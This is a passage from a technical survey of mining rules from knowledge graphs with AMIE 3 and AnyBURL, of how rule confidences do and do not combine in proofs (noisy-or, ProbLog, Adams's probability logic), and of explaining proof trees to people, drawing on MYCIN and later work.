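The second of these rules applies to anyone with a recorded home, and would have low confidence in most graphs. A specific rule can be worth keeping even if a general rule covers the same cases. Betz and colleagues illustrate this with invented scores, giving "people speak the official language of their country" a confidence of 0.8 and "people who live in Germany speak German" a confidence of 0.95. The specific rule also works if the graph doesn't list Germany's official language.

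AnyBURL then estimates the confidence of each new rule. It picks a random starting entity, follows the relations in the body by random steps, and records the pair of entities at the two ends. By default, it repeats this until it has 1,000 different pairs, or stops earlier if it keeps finding the same ones. The estimate is the share of these pairs that the head relation connects in the graph. This estimate can be biased because every starting entity is equally likely to be picked, however many predictions the rule makes about it. The program keeps the rule if its support and confidence are high enough, then goes back to sampling.

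The most productive rule lengths and shapes depend on the graph, so AnyBURL reassigns its processor threads every five seconds in proportion to how well each kind of path did the last time it was sampled. It measures this by multiplying the number of correct predictions by their confidence, with a preference for short rules.

AnyBURL also requires different variables in a rule to stand for different things. The following rule shows why:

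```
speaks(X,L) ← parent_of(X,A), parent_of(B,A), speaks(B,L)
```

The rule is meant to predict that people speak the languages of their child's other parent. Without the restriction that X and B must differ, they could be the same person, and the rule would predict each parent's languages from those same languages, which would inflate its confidence. An ordinary definite clause allows two variables to take the same value. Anyone who passes AnyBURL's rules to a proof checker therefore has to add conditions such as `different(X,B)`, or the checker will accept steps that the miner never counted.

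| | AMIE 3 | AnyBURL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | from general to specific | from sampled paths to rules |
| Finds every rule above the thresholds | yes | no |
| Scores | exact | estimates from samples |
| Shape of the body | any closed rule | paths only |
| Constants | optional, and slow | yes |
| Conditions per rule, by default | up to 2 | up to 3 |

### Results on large graphs

Researchers usually test mined rules by link prediction. They hide some of the facts in a graph, mine rules from the rest, and turn each hidden fact into two questions. If the fact is `speaks(anna, portuguese)`, the questions are "What does Anna speak?" and "Who speaks Portuguese?" The program answers each question with a ranked list of candidates, starting with those predicted by the rules with the highest confidence. Before scoring, the researchers remove any other known correct answers from the list, so that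 the program doesn't lose marks for ranking them above the hidden one.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank over all questions, where the rank is the position of the hidden answer. If the answer comes third for one of two questions and second for the other, the MRR is (1/3 + 1/2)/2 = 0.42. A perfect score is 1. Moving an answer from second place to first adds 0.5 to its term in the average, while moving it from 100th to 99th adds about 0.0001.

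Betz and colleagues use three large graphs to compare the miners with embedding methods, which learn a list of numbers for each entity and relation and use them to calculate how plausible a fact is. The times cover loading the graph, learning and answering the test questions, but those for embedding methods come from other publications and other hardware.

| Graph | Method | Total time | Rules | MRR |
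| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YAGO3-10 (1.1 million facts) | AnyBURL, 100 s of learning | 5 min | 738,000 | 0.561 |
| | AMIE 3, default | 30 s | 224 | 0.375 |
| | AMIE 3, up to 3 conditions | 74 min | 2,561 | 0.405 |
| | best embedding | over 20 h | – | 0.576 |
| Wikidata5M (21 million facts) | AnyBURL, 100 s of learning | 25 min | 85,000 | 0.310 |
| | AnyBURL, 10,000 s of learning | 4.8 h | 4.3 million | 0.353 |
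| | AMIE 3, default | 26 min | 3,700 | 0.188 |
| | best embedding-based system | about 10 days | – | 0.336 |
| Freebase (339 million facts) | AnyBURL, 100 s of learning | 25 min | 113,000 | 0.699 |
| | AnyBURL, 10,000 s of learning | 3.4 h | 3.2 million | 0.711 |
| | AMIE 3, default | over 24 h | – | – |
| | best embedding | over 9 h | – | 0.678 |

On the two largest graphs, AnyBURL was both faster and more accurate than the embedding methods. The gap between AnyBURL and AMIE 3 is harder to interpret because it reflects the kinds of rule they mined as much as how they searched. Most of AnyBURL's rules contain constants, and AMIE 3 did not finish within 24 hours on any of the three graphs with constants allowed. AMIE's 224 rules for YAGO3-10 are also few enough for a person to read in an afternoon, an advantage that MRR doesn't measure.

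Rules do worse on some smaller graphs. On FB15k-237, AnyBURL's rules scored 0.331 with the same simple ranking, while A*Net, a neural network that works directly on the graph, scored 0.411. Better methods for combining the confidences of several rules narrow this gap but don't close it.

### When a high confidence misleads

Wang and Li found a striking failure of PCA confidence among the rules that AMIE had mined from YAGO2:

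```
is_politician_of(X,S) ← lives_in(X,T), is_located_in(T,S)
```

Under one mined rule, anyone who lives in a place is a politician of the state that contains it. The rule has a PCA confidence of 85%, but only 13% of its predictions were correct.

Suppose, for example, that the rule makes one prediction for each of 1,000 residents, and the graph lists seven of them as politicians, six in the predicted state. The PCA confidence is 6/7, the same as for R2, because the other 993 people are excluded from the calculation. Excluding missing entries is reasonable for languages, since everyone speaks one and a missing entry means that nobody recorded it, but a missing entry for political office nearly always means that the person isn't a politician.

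PCA confidence can also be too low. Ławrynowicz and colleagues point out that it would treat "Emmanuel Macron speaks English" as false if a graph listed only French for him. The one counterexample to R2 may be a mistake of this kind, since a person with only English on record may well speak Portuguese too. The assumption works best for relations where all or most subjects have only one value, such as place of birth.

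Wang and Li's alternative, soft confidence, uses the types of entities, such as "person" or "politician". For each entity with no recorded value, it estimates the probability P that the entity should have one. P is the share of entities of the same type that do have a recorded value, and if an entity has several types, the calculation uses the highest share. The formula is

```
soft confidence = support / (number of predictions − sum of P over entities with no value)
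```

If 80% of the people in the graph have a recorded language, P is 0.8 for each of the three people without one, and R2's score is 6/(10 − 2.4) = 0.79. The score would equal PCA confidence if P were 1 and standard confidence if P were 0. In the example of the 1,000 residents, P is 0.007 for anyone whose only type is "person", and the politician rule's score falls to about 0.006.

In a test on the knowledge graph DBpedia, Wang and Li hid 40% of the facts and used the 500 best rules from each system to predict them. Their rules produced fewer predictions than those of AMIE+, an earlier version of AMIE, but more of the predictions were among the hidden facts. This is only indirect evidence for the new measure, because the two systems had also found different candidate rules. Lajus and colleagues list two further refinements, GPRO and GRANK, which AMIE 3 can calculate. GPRO corrects PCA confidence's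 tendency to underestimate a prediction when several entities share the same value.

None of these scores directly measures how often a rule is right about facts not in the graph, so someone has to check a sample of the new predictions by hand or against another source. Ławrynowicz and colleagues give a precision of 30% to 40% on such predictions for AMIE's rules on YAGO2, higher than earlier miners achieved.

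A rule can also be accurate but almost never apply. Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026), in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, ran AnyBURL for an hour and then kept only the top 1% of its rules under each of several measures. The table gives the resulting MRR.

| Graph | All rules | Best 1% by support | Best 1% by standard confidence | Best 1% by PCA confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WN18RR (words) | 0.496 | 0.483 | 0.356 | 0.058 |
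| FB15k-237 | 0.332 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.092 |
| CoDEx-M | 0.320 | 0.311 | 0.154 | 0.194 |
| YAGO3-10 | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.457 | 0.407 |

On WN18RR, the rules with the highest PCA confidence found the right answer to only 6% of the questions, but with an MRR of 0.93 on those questions. The rules with the highest support found it for 72% of the questions, with an MRR of 0.67. But on YAGO3-10, PCA confidence did slightly better than support when Eiter and colleagues kept 10% of the rules instead of 1%.

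They also tested whether stopping AnyBURL early is enough. On YAGO3-10, the first 2,742 rules it found had an MRR of 0.055, while the same number of rules chosen by support from the full hour's output had an MRR of 0.461. Small rule sets matter because nobody can review millions of rules, and Eiter and colleagues note that language models also perform worse when given too many rules.

### Branches and loops in the body

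A path can't express every useful body. Wang and Li give the example of a rule that people die where they were born. It is often wrong if the place is a small town, and right much more often if the place is a country. The better version has conditions on the type of each entity:

```
died_in(X,Y) ← born_in(X,Y), type(X, person), type(Y, country)
```

The type conditions branch off from the path, so the body is tree-shaped. On YAGO2, with up to four relations per rule (not counting types), RDF2Rules found 1,766 rules in under 6 minutes without types, and 8,351 in 52 minutes with them. In the DBpedia test, the typed rules made fewer predictions than the untyped ones, but more of them were among the hidden facts.

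Other bodies contain loops. Ławrynowicz and colleagues give a rule that someone speaks the official language of a country if they were both born there and have its nationality:

```
speaks(X,L) ← birth_country(X,C), nationality(X,C), official_language(C,L)
```

Two edges connect X and C, so the body is neither a path nor a tree. The extra condition excludes people who were born in a country but don't have its nationality, some of whom grew up elsewhere. AMIE can find this rule if the user allows four atoms, but AnyBURL can't because it generates only rules whose bodies are paths.

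These shapes greatly enlarge the search. A three-step path has four variables, and a branch can start at any of them, along any of the 237 relations, in either direction, which gives 4 × 237 × 2 = 1,896 ways to add one branch. Adding one to each of the 106 million paths gives about 200 billion bodies for each head, with some counted more than once. Loops can also make a single body slow to match, as in the rule for colouring a map. Paths and trees are easier to match because a program can check one condition at a time and store only the entities it can reach. Some of that advantage disappears if all the variables must have different values, since the program then has to store the earlier entities too.

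### Language models as a source of candidates

A miner treats `official_language` as an arbitrary label and has to discover from the data that it is relevant to `speaks`. A language model can guess this from the names. ChatRule, a system that Linhao Luo and colleagues presented in 2023, uses such guesses in place of an exhaustive search. It samples paths from the graph, converts them to text, and prompts a language model to write general rules for a relation based on them. It then ranks the proposed rules by their support and confidence, calculated on the graph.

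Like ordinary mining, this division of labour depends on a program being able to test a rule with one head separately from all other rules. Testing a bad proposal takes one database query, and the rule can be discarded if its scores are low. However, the model may miss good rules, and it has little information about a relation with a cryptic name. Testing against the data also doesn't catch every bad proposal. The rule about politicians would pass a filter based on PCA confidence whether a language model or AMIE had suggested it.

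Results on public graphs may also overstate how well the method works. Many of these graphs draw on Wikipedia or Wikidata, which language models are commonly trained on, so a model may already have seen the hidden facts. A private graph, or one with facts from after the model's training, would better test whether the model can propose rules for data it doesn't know.

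## What does a proof show when its rules have exceptions?

Suppose R2 has a confidence of 0.8 and the other fifth of its predictions are wrong. R2 is then false as a statement about every resident of every country. A checker doesn't use the confidence, so it accepts Anna's tree as before. It would also accept the same tree for a neighbour in Porto who speaks only Ukrainian.

A proof tree guarantees its conclusion for every set of atoms that obeys the rules. If R2 has exceptions, the real world doesn't obey it, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the real world. The tree is still useful because it contains only one ground instance of each rule, both about Anna. If those two instances and the three facts hold, she speaks Portuguese, no matter how many other people are exceptions. We still have to work out the probability that all five hold.

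### How uncertainty adds up along a chain

Suppose a proof starts from facts that are certain and has five steps, each of which holds with probability 0.9. If the steps are independent, all five hold with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The probability is highest, at 0.9, if the steps all fail in the same cases. It is lowest, at 0.5, if no two steps ever fail together, because the five failure probabilities of 0.1 then add up. Someone who doesn't know how the steps are related can conclude only that the probability is between 0.5 and 0.9.

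The lower figure is a case of a general theorem. The uncertainty of a statement is the probability that it is false. If a conclusion follows logically from some premises, its uncertainty is at most the sum of theirs. This is because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. The philosopher Ernest Adams built a logic around this bound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes first proved the bound in 1966.

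Suppose the two ground rules about Anna have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and each of the three facts has a probability of 0.99. The uncertainties add up to 0.1 + 0.2 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.33, so Anna speaks Portuguese with probability at least 0.67. The theorem gives no upper limit, since she may have learnt Portuguese for a reason that isn't in the tree.

A proof with many premises can have a false conclusion even when each premise is very probable. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the statement that a given ticket loses has an uncertainty of 0.001. Together, the 1,000 statements imply that every ticket loses, which is certainly false. Adams and Levine point out that this paradox depends on having many premises. A conclusion drawn from only two of the statements would have a probability of at least 0.998. With ten steps of probability 0.9, the lower bound is zero. *Degradation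 in Probability Logic* describes how extra premises widen the range of possible probabilities for the conclusion. The sum of uncertainties counts each premise once, however often the tree repeats it, so a proof graph and the huge tree it represents have the same bound.

The plain sum is too pessimistic if the conclusion has more than one proof. Suppose one premise is that Anna has a home in Porto and another is that she has a home in Lisbon, each with an uncertainty of 0.2. The premise about the official language has an uncertainty of 0.1, and everything else is certain. The sum is 0.5, but one home is enough to make her a resident. Adams and Levine proved a tighter bound that weights each premise by how essential it is. The language premise has a weight of 1, because there is no proof without it. Each home premise has a weight of ½, because there is still a proof unless both are false. The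 weighted sum is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3.

### Why confidences do not chain

These calculations need the probability that a ground rule holds for the person in question. A confidence is a share of all the cases that match a rule's body, and using it as that probability can go completely wrong. Penguins are birds and most birds fly, but no penguin does. *Rational Nonmonotonic Reasoning (2013)* gives probabilities for this example that amount to the following numbers of creatures out of 1,000:

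| | Can fly | Cannot fly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penguins | 0 | 10 |
| Other birds | 90 | 10 |
| Not birds | 2 | 888 |

Two rules fit these figures well:

```
bird(X) ← penguin(X)        confidence 1
can_fly(X) ← bird(X)        confidence 90/110 = 0.82
```

If Pingu is a penguin, the two rules give a valid proof tree for `can_fly(pingu)`. Adding up the rules' uncertainties, 0 and 0.18, suggests that Pingu can fly with probability at least 0.82, but the correct probability is 0.

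Adams's bound still holds, but 0.82 is the wrong number to put into it. For a creature picked at random from the 1,000, "if it is a bird, it can fly" has a probability of 0.98, because it is false only for the 20 flightless birds. The bound then gives at least 0.98 for "if it is a penguin, it can fly". This is correct but useless, since that statement's probability of 0.99 comes entirely from the 990 creatures that are not penguins. For Pingu, a known penguin, the ground rule `can_fly(pingu) ← bird(pingu)` has a probability of 0, so the bound guarantees only a probability of at least 0.

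The figure of 0.82 is right for a bird we know nothing else about. *Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds (2013)* gives this condition for the usual example of a bird called Tweety, which probably flies if, to the best of our knowledge, it is a randomly selected bird. A two-step tree easily breaks the condition, because the first step picks out a particular group and the second applies a figure measured on a wider one.

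Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, gave a non-statistical example. Its premises are that Smith will retire if Brown beats him in an election, and that Brown will win if Smith dies before polling day. Chaining them gives the conclusion that Smith will retire if he dies before polling day. Adams proposed judging a conditional by whether it would be sensible to bet on it, with no money changing hands if the condition is false. By this test, the conclusion can be a terrible bet even when both premises are good ones.

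The same thing can happen with R2. Suppose 800 of a country's 1,000 residents speak its official language, and 100 residents arrived this year. All the new arrivals are residents, but the 200 people who don't speak the language could include every one of them. A larger group can't consist entirely of exceptions. If 500 residents live in cities, at most 200 of them don't speak the language, so at least 60% do. In general, if a rule has confidence c and the group makes up a share t of the cases that the rule covers, the rule is right for at least this share of the group:

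```
1 − (1 − c)/t        or 0, if this is negative
```

This is a special case of a formula that Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2015) proved in *Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities* for groups that may lie only partly inside the wider one. They note that without information about the group's size, the two conditional probabilities put no limits on the third. In their theory this is true even if both are 1, because they allow conditions with probability zero. In a finite graph, though, two rules with no exceptions chain safely.

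Another remedy is to measure the second rule only on cases that satisfy the first. If A, B and C are the three properties in the chain, then

```
P(C given A) ≥ P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)
```

For the penguins, the last factor is the share of penguins that can fly, which is 0, so the product is 0. Logicians call this pattern of inference "cut". *Probability Logic (2019)* relates it closely to modus ponens, the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B".

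New information can also change a probability while leaving a proof valid. In *Rational Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, a program given only the fact that Tweety is a bird bets that Tweety can fly. Given the further fact that Tweety is a penguin, it bets the other way. The proof tree for `can_fly(tweety)` is valid in both cases. Bamber (1995), in *A Characterization of Probabilistic Entailment in Adams' Logic of Conditionals*, shows that Adams's logic supports a common remedy in rule-based systems, letting the more specific rule override the general one. If nearly all penguins are birds and nearly all penguins are flightless, then nearly all penguins that are birds are flightless, whatever is true of birds in general. One definite clause cannot override another, so the bird rule would need a negated condition that excludes penguins.

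### Several proofs of one answer

Hundreds of mined rules may predict the same fact, each with its own confidence. Betz and colleagues give an example with three rules:

```
0.64    works_for(X,Y) ← intern_at(X,Y)
0.44    works_for(X,Y) ← student_at(X,A), located_in(A,B), located_in(Y,B)
0.41    works_for(X,Y) ← student_at(X,A), cooperates_with(A,Y)
```

Suppose all three rules predict that Anna works for a company, while only the last two predict it for Lisa. The simplest score is the highest confidence among the rules that apply. Noisy-or is the probability that at least one of these rules is right, assuming they are independent. For Anna, this is 1 − (0.36 × 0.56 × 0.59). A compromise is to apply noisy-or to only the few best rules.

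| Method | Anna | Lisa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Noisy-or | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Noisy-or, two best rules | 0.80 | 0.67 |

*On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Betz, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) proves that the maximum confidence is the exact probability of a prediction if its rules are as strongly correlated as their confidences allow. The paper treats each rule as a statement that is true with a probability equal to its confidence, and a prediction as true if at least one of its rules is true. If the rules are independent, noisy-or gives the probability instead. For confidences of 0.64 and 0.44, the highest possible correlation is 0.66, and the weaker rule is then true only when the stronger one is too. Both are true with probability 0.44 and only the stronger one with probability 0.20, so the prediction is true with probability 0.64.

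Neither assumption holds for all real rules. "People who live in London speak English" and "people who live in the UK speak English" are nearly the same evidence, so noisy-or overestimates their combined weight. Betz and colleagues contrast this pair with two rules that predict who plays football for Germany. The rule based on being born in Germany has a confidence of 0.05, and the rule based on playing for Bayern Munich has a confidence of 0.30. Taking the maximum, 0.30, underestimates the chance that a player who meets both conditions plays for Germany.

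Noisy-or gives 0.335 for a German-born Bayern player, and even that may be too low. Few players born elsewhere can play for Germany, so the share who do is probably well above the club-wide figure among Bayern's German-born players. As with the penguins, the rules' separate confidences don't determine what happens when both conditions hold. Adding a rule also can't lower a score under either method. A miner would discard the rule that penguins fly, since it has no correct predictions, and Pingu would keep the 0.82 from the bird rule.

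A third approach learns a weight for each rule from the graph. The program turns known facts into questions, collects the rules that predict each candidate answer, and labels the candidate 1 if the graph contains it and 0 if not. Logistic regression then adds up the weights of the rules that predict a candidate and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Two redundant rules can share the weight that either would have had alone. The candidates labeled 0 can include true facts that nobody recorded, so this number estimates whether a fact is in the graph rather than whether it is true.

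Betz and colleagues compare these methods on FB15k-237 by mean reciprocal rank:

| Method | MRR |
| --- | --- |
| Noisy-or | 0.329 |
| Maximum, with ties broken by the next-best rules | 0.331 |
| Noisy-or, five best rules | 0.348 |
| Learned weights, none of them negative | 0.365 |
| ComplEx (embedding) | 0.348 |
| RESCAL (embedding) | 0.357 |
| A*Net (graph neural network) | 0.411 |

The paper describes ComplEx as the best of the embedding models, although RESCAL scores higher in the paper's table. Learned weights score higher than both and close about two fifths of the gap between the maximum and A*Net. On WN18RR, a graph of relations between words, learning the same kind of weights raises the score only from 0.497 to 0.500.

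Which simple method works better seems to depend on how redundant the rules are. AnyBURL's rule sets contain many near-duplicates, and on YAGO3-10 the maximum with tie-breaking scored 0.566 while noisy-or scored 0.456. AMIE 3 finds far fewer rules, and with those, noisy-or did better on FB15k-237, by 0.284 to 0.247. Both comparisons come from the 2023 paper by Betz and colleagues, who also tested SAFRAN, a system that learns which rules belong together. On FB15k-237 it scored 0.008 higher than noisy-or with a tuned number of rules, but took about 24 hours instead of 14 minutes.

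MRR depends only on the order of the candidates, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. A good MRR therefore doesn't show that predictions scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

### Full inference with ProbLog

ProbLog is a version of Prolog in which clauses can have probabilities. It considers every combination of clauses that might hold, treats the clauses as independent, and adds up the probabilities of the combinations from which the answer follows. Unlike noisy-or, it takes account of proofs with several steps. Betz and colleagues illustrate the difference with three rules and one fact:

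```
E1   0.82    speaks(X, english) ← lives_in(X, london)
E2   0.81    speaks(X, english) ← lives_in(X, uk)
E3   0.79    lives_in(X, uk) ← lives_in(X, london)

lives_in(marta, london)
```

There are two proofs that Marta speaks English. One uses E1 alone, and the other uses E3 and then E2. The answer follows from five of the eight possible combinations of rules:

| Rules that hold | Probability |
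| --- | --- |
| E1 only | 0.82 × 0.19 × 0.21 = 0.033 |
| E1 and E2 | 0.82 × 0.81 × 0.21 = 0.139 |
| E1 and E3 | 0.82 × 0.19 × 0.79 = 0.123 |
| E2 and E3 | 0.18 × 0.81 × 0.79 = 0.115 |
| all three | 0.82 × 0.81 × 0.79 = 0.525 |
| Total | 0.935 |

Noisy-or gives 0.82, because E1 is the only rule that predicts the answer directly from the stored fact. The four rows that include E1 add up to 0.82. The remaining 0.115 comes from the case where E1 fails but the two-step proof works. ProbLog's result is never lower than noisy-or's, because it counts the same combinations and sometimes more.

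The higher figure isn't necessarily better. E1's confidence comes directly from people like Marta, because the graph lists English for 82% of the people it places in London. The two-step proof starts from the same fact about her and adds no new evidence, so there is no good reason for its confidence to exceed 0.82. E3's 0.79 is also an odd measure of exceptions. Everyone who lives in London lives in the UK, so the missing 21% can only come from gaps in the graph.

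If the graph also contains `lives_in(marta, uk)`, both methods give 0.966. E2 then applies directly, and E3 makes no difference. ProbLog, like noisy-or, counts the London rule and the UK rule as independent evidence, so full inference doesn't solve the problem of redundant rules.

### Applying each rule once

Betz and colleagues therefore apply each mined rule once, to the stored facts only, and never feed its predictions into another rule. One of their reasons is the storage and computation that full inference would need. AnyBURL found about 5 million rules for FB15k-237, and they estimate in the 2023 paper that storing just the rules' direct predictions, with some indices, would take more than 600 GB. Full inference would also have to combine those predictions in further steps and keep track of the probabilities.

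They also argue that chaining would rarely help. With millions of rules, some rule nearly always predicts the right answer already, and the hard part is ranking that answer above the wrong ones. Where several steps are useful, a single longer rule can replace them. For Anna, that rule goes from her town to its country and then to the official language.

Another advantage of the longer rule is that a miner measures its confidence on exactly the cases that match the whole chain. In the penguin example, a miner that tested `can_fly(X) ← penguin(X), bird(X)` would find no correct predictions and reject it, although each of the two separate rules looks good.

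Mined rules used in this way give each prediction a proof tree of height 1, with the prediction at the root and stored facts directly below it. One answer may have hundreds of such trees. Checking a tree takes little more than one match and a few lookups. Under the maximum or noisy-or, a single tree shows only that the score is at least the confidence of its rule, since other rules can only raise it. Confirming the exact score would require searching the whole rule set to show that no other rule applies.

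### Where chaining is still worthwhile

A longer rule can replace a chain of rules only if a miner can find it, and miners limit the number of conditions in a rule. Two mined rules, each at AnyBURL's default limit of three conditions, can together reach an answer that no single rule in the set can. Betz and colleagues accept that chaining is beneficial in many cases. Recursive relations are a stronger case for chaining, because a rule of fixed length can follow a line of ancestors for only a fixed number of generations.

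Chaining is also safe in the common case where the first step applies a mined rule to stored facts and every later step uses a rule without exceptions, such as a definition. The conclusion is then at least as probable as the mined rule's prediction, however many steps follow. Applying the mined rule after the exceptionless rules is risky. For example, "Penguins are birds" has no exceptions, but a mined rule about birds can still be wrong about penguins.

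Some recent systems drop the assumption of independence by learning which rules hold together. Patil, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Circuits for Knowledge Graph Completion with Reduced Rule Sets*, collect sets of rules that work together in the training data and learn a probability for each set. They add up the probabilities of all the sets that imply an answer, so two rules that always occur together count once. Across eight graphs, their method used 70% to 96% fewer rules than AnyBURL's standard ranking and kept about 91% of that ranking's best performance on average. On UMLS, a small medical graph, 1,000 rules placed the right answer in the top ten as often as 25,000 did. However, learning the probabilities is slow, taking over two and a half hours for 2,600 rules about family relations.

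*CLARK* (Khan, Gherardini et al., 2026) learns the weights of mined rules inside a full reasoner, which can chain the rules. One of the rule learners it tests keeps a candidate rule only if adding it to the whole program makes the records of held-out patients more probable. A rule that repeats what the others already imply raises that probability little, whatever its confidence. The paper reports better classification on two medical datasets, but the test refits the weights for every candidate, which would take a lot of computation with 5 million rules.

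## Does a proof tree explain an answer to a person?

A proof tree lets a reader find the exact step they disagree with. Someone who knows that Anna moved to Porto last month can accept the three facts and R1 but reject the use of R2 in her case. To judge whether she is a resident of Portugal, they need only R1 and two facts. But people who worked with early systems of this kind had questions whose answers were not in the rules, and experiments have not yet shown that one way of presenting a proof makes it easier to understand than another.

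### MYCIN's "why" and "how"

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. Each of its rules resembled a definite clause with an added number for the strength of the evidence. The program chained backwards from its goal and prompted the doctor for facts it could not derive.

A doctor using MYCIN could respond to its questions by typing WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN displays the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the infection also began outside hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8) that the organism belongs to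 the enterobacteria. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN displays the rule that uses this category to identify the organism.

HOW works in the other direction. If the doctor asks how MYCIN determined the organism's use of oxygen, it cites Rule 27. If the doctor asks how it established that the organism is gram-negative, it replies, "You said so", and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

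Asking MYCIN WHY corresponds to moving one step towards the root of a proof tree, and asking HOW corresponds to moving one step towards the leaves. MYCIN also recorded which rules failed and the condition that made each one fail, so it could explain why it had not reached a conclusion. A proof tree alone cannot provide this explanation because it contains only successful steps. MYCIN's rules used a vocabulary of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English and nobody had to write explanations separately.

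### Why is the rule true?

William Clancey worked on MYCIN and later on GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of Clancey's 1983 article, explains that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this explanation, so it could show that it had applied the rule but not why the rule was right. A doctor who knows the reason can break the rule when the infection might kill the child.

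Clancey also objected that MYCIN could not explain the order of its questions. It tried rules in the order people had entered them, so there was often no medical reason for asking about alcoholism before steroids. In other cases the order had a purpose. The rule about alcoholism first checked that the patient was over 17, to avoid asking about a child's drinking, but MYCIN could not explain this because it stored the check in the same way as the medical evidence.

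The objection about order matters less for definite clauses, because the order of the search doesn't affect what follows from them. The order still matters to a student who wants to learn how to search, or to a user who wonders why the program is asking something. The objection about reasons applies in full, because Anna's tree shows that R2 was applied but not why residents of a country tend to speak its official language. If they speak it because they went to school there, a reader needs to know this to judge whether the rule suits Anna.

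One could add the reasons as further rules, but Clancey points out that this has no natural end, since explaining how tetracycline builds up in bone soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. In practice, people are satisfied when an explanation reaches something familiar, and few would ask why stained teeth are undesirable. Some rules, such as the rule that a male patient is not pregnant, need no further explanation because they are definitions or common knowledge. R1 is nearly a definition, but R2 is not.

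Reasoning through every cause can also make a program worse at diagnosis. The program would need evidence for each step, but doctors often can't observe how bacteria entered the body and have to infer it from the diagnosis. Clancey therefore kept the causal account separate from the rules. One of his programs related the conditions of MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis to the stages of an infection. For alcoholism, it explained that bacteria from the mouth and throat can reach the lungs, and that the patient has weaker defences. NEOMYCIN, a reorganised version of MYCIN, had separate rules for the order of the search, such as considering common causes before unusual ones. Recovering the purpose of MYCIN's rules took many hours of discussion with the people who wrote them.

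Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, proposed recording the reasons while writing the program. His example was an adviser on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in large doses. The old version could report that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 because of high calcium, but not why calcium mattered. Swartout's system, XPLAIN, generated the adviser from medical facts and general principles and recorded how it did so. One principle was to give less of a drug to patients with a condition that worsens its harmful effects. XPLAIN could then trace the lower dose back to this principle and to the effect of calcium on the heart. A user still has to trust those facts and principles or look for evidence elsewhere.

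There is some evidence that users want such reasons. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, showed 20 practising auditors the output of a simulated expert system with three kinds of explanation: a trace of the steps, a justification and an account of the strategy. Justifications changed the auditors' attitudes towards the system the most. But greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is good, and it doesn't show that the auditors understood the reasoning better.

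Clancey later changed his mind about what a justification is. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) describes it as a record of why people designed a rule as they did, including what was wrong with earlier versions, rather than an objective demonstration that the rule is correct. If he were starting again, he would give students MYCIN and challenge them to find cases where it fails and explain why.

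### Which proof should a person see?

An answer may have hundreds of proofs, or infinitely many if the rules are recursive, so a small one is the obvious choice. Forward chaining in stages finds a tree of the least height. To find a tree with the fewest nodes, we can give each fact a size of 1, and each derived atom a size of 1 plus the total size of its conditions. The tree for Anna's residence then has 3 nodes, and the tree for her speaking Portuguese has 5.

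The program always processes the available atom with the lowest weight next. Because a conclusion has a higher weight than any of its conditions, no lighter proof of that atom can turn up later. Donald Knuth published this method in 1977 as a generalisation of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. The resulting proof never uses an atom to prove itself. If `married(bob, sara)` is a fact, it has a weight of 1, while deriving it by swapping the names twice would give it a weight of 3.

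The problem becomes harder if repeated atoms count only once, as they do in a proof graph. Suppose a team needs speakers of three languages:

```
ready ← covers(portuguese), covers(finnish), covers(greek)
covers(L) ← member(P), speaks(P,L)
```

If `member` and `speaks` are stored facts, every tree for `ready` has 10 nodes. But if Anna speaks both Portuguese and Finnish, a proof can use `member(anna)` twice, so the reader has only nine different atoms to check. The proof with the fewest different atoms uses the smallest group of people who together speak all the languages. For longer lists of languages, finding this group is the set cover problem, which is at least as hard as SAT.

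The smallest proof isn't always the best explanation. If someone has stored `speaks(anna, portuguese)` as a fact, the smallest tree has a single node and gives no reason. *The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025) uses several measures besides size, including depth and cutwidth. Cutwidth is the number of statements a reader has to keep in mind when reading the proof in the best order. For Anna's proof, it is two, because the reader can establish her residence before reading about the official language. A reader who started with the language would have to keep three statements in mind.

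*On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) reports interviews with 10 people who often worked with description logics, the logics behind many ontologies. When they compared two proofs of the same statement about skin physiology, six found the condensed one easier, one preferred the detailed one, and three saw no difference. In a later task with another ontology, participants found a detailed proof easier than an optimised one. The best length may depend on the proof and on what the reader already knows. *Evonne* (2022), a proof viewer for ontologies, lets users mark the terms they know and hide parts of the proof.

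### Recording derivations in large programs

In database research, an answer's provenance is information about where it came from. Soufflé, a Datalog engine often used to analyse software, stores a short note with each derived atom instead of a complete tree. When a user asks about an atom, the engine searches backwards for a rule and conditions that produce it, then repeats this for each condition the user wants to expand.

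*Provenance for Large-scale Datalog* tested this on analyses of Java programs. The top 20 levels of a tree could contain over 15,000 nodes, and full trees could be more than 200 levels high. Nobody could read such a tree, and computing it would be impractical because its size grows exponentially. But expanding one node took less than a millisecond on average, so a programmer can follow a single suspicious branch, essentially as MYCIN's HOW allowed for much smaller proofs.

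### Experiments with proof formats

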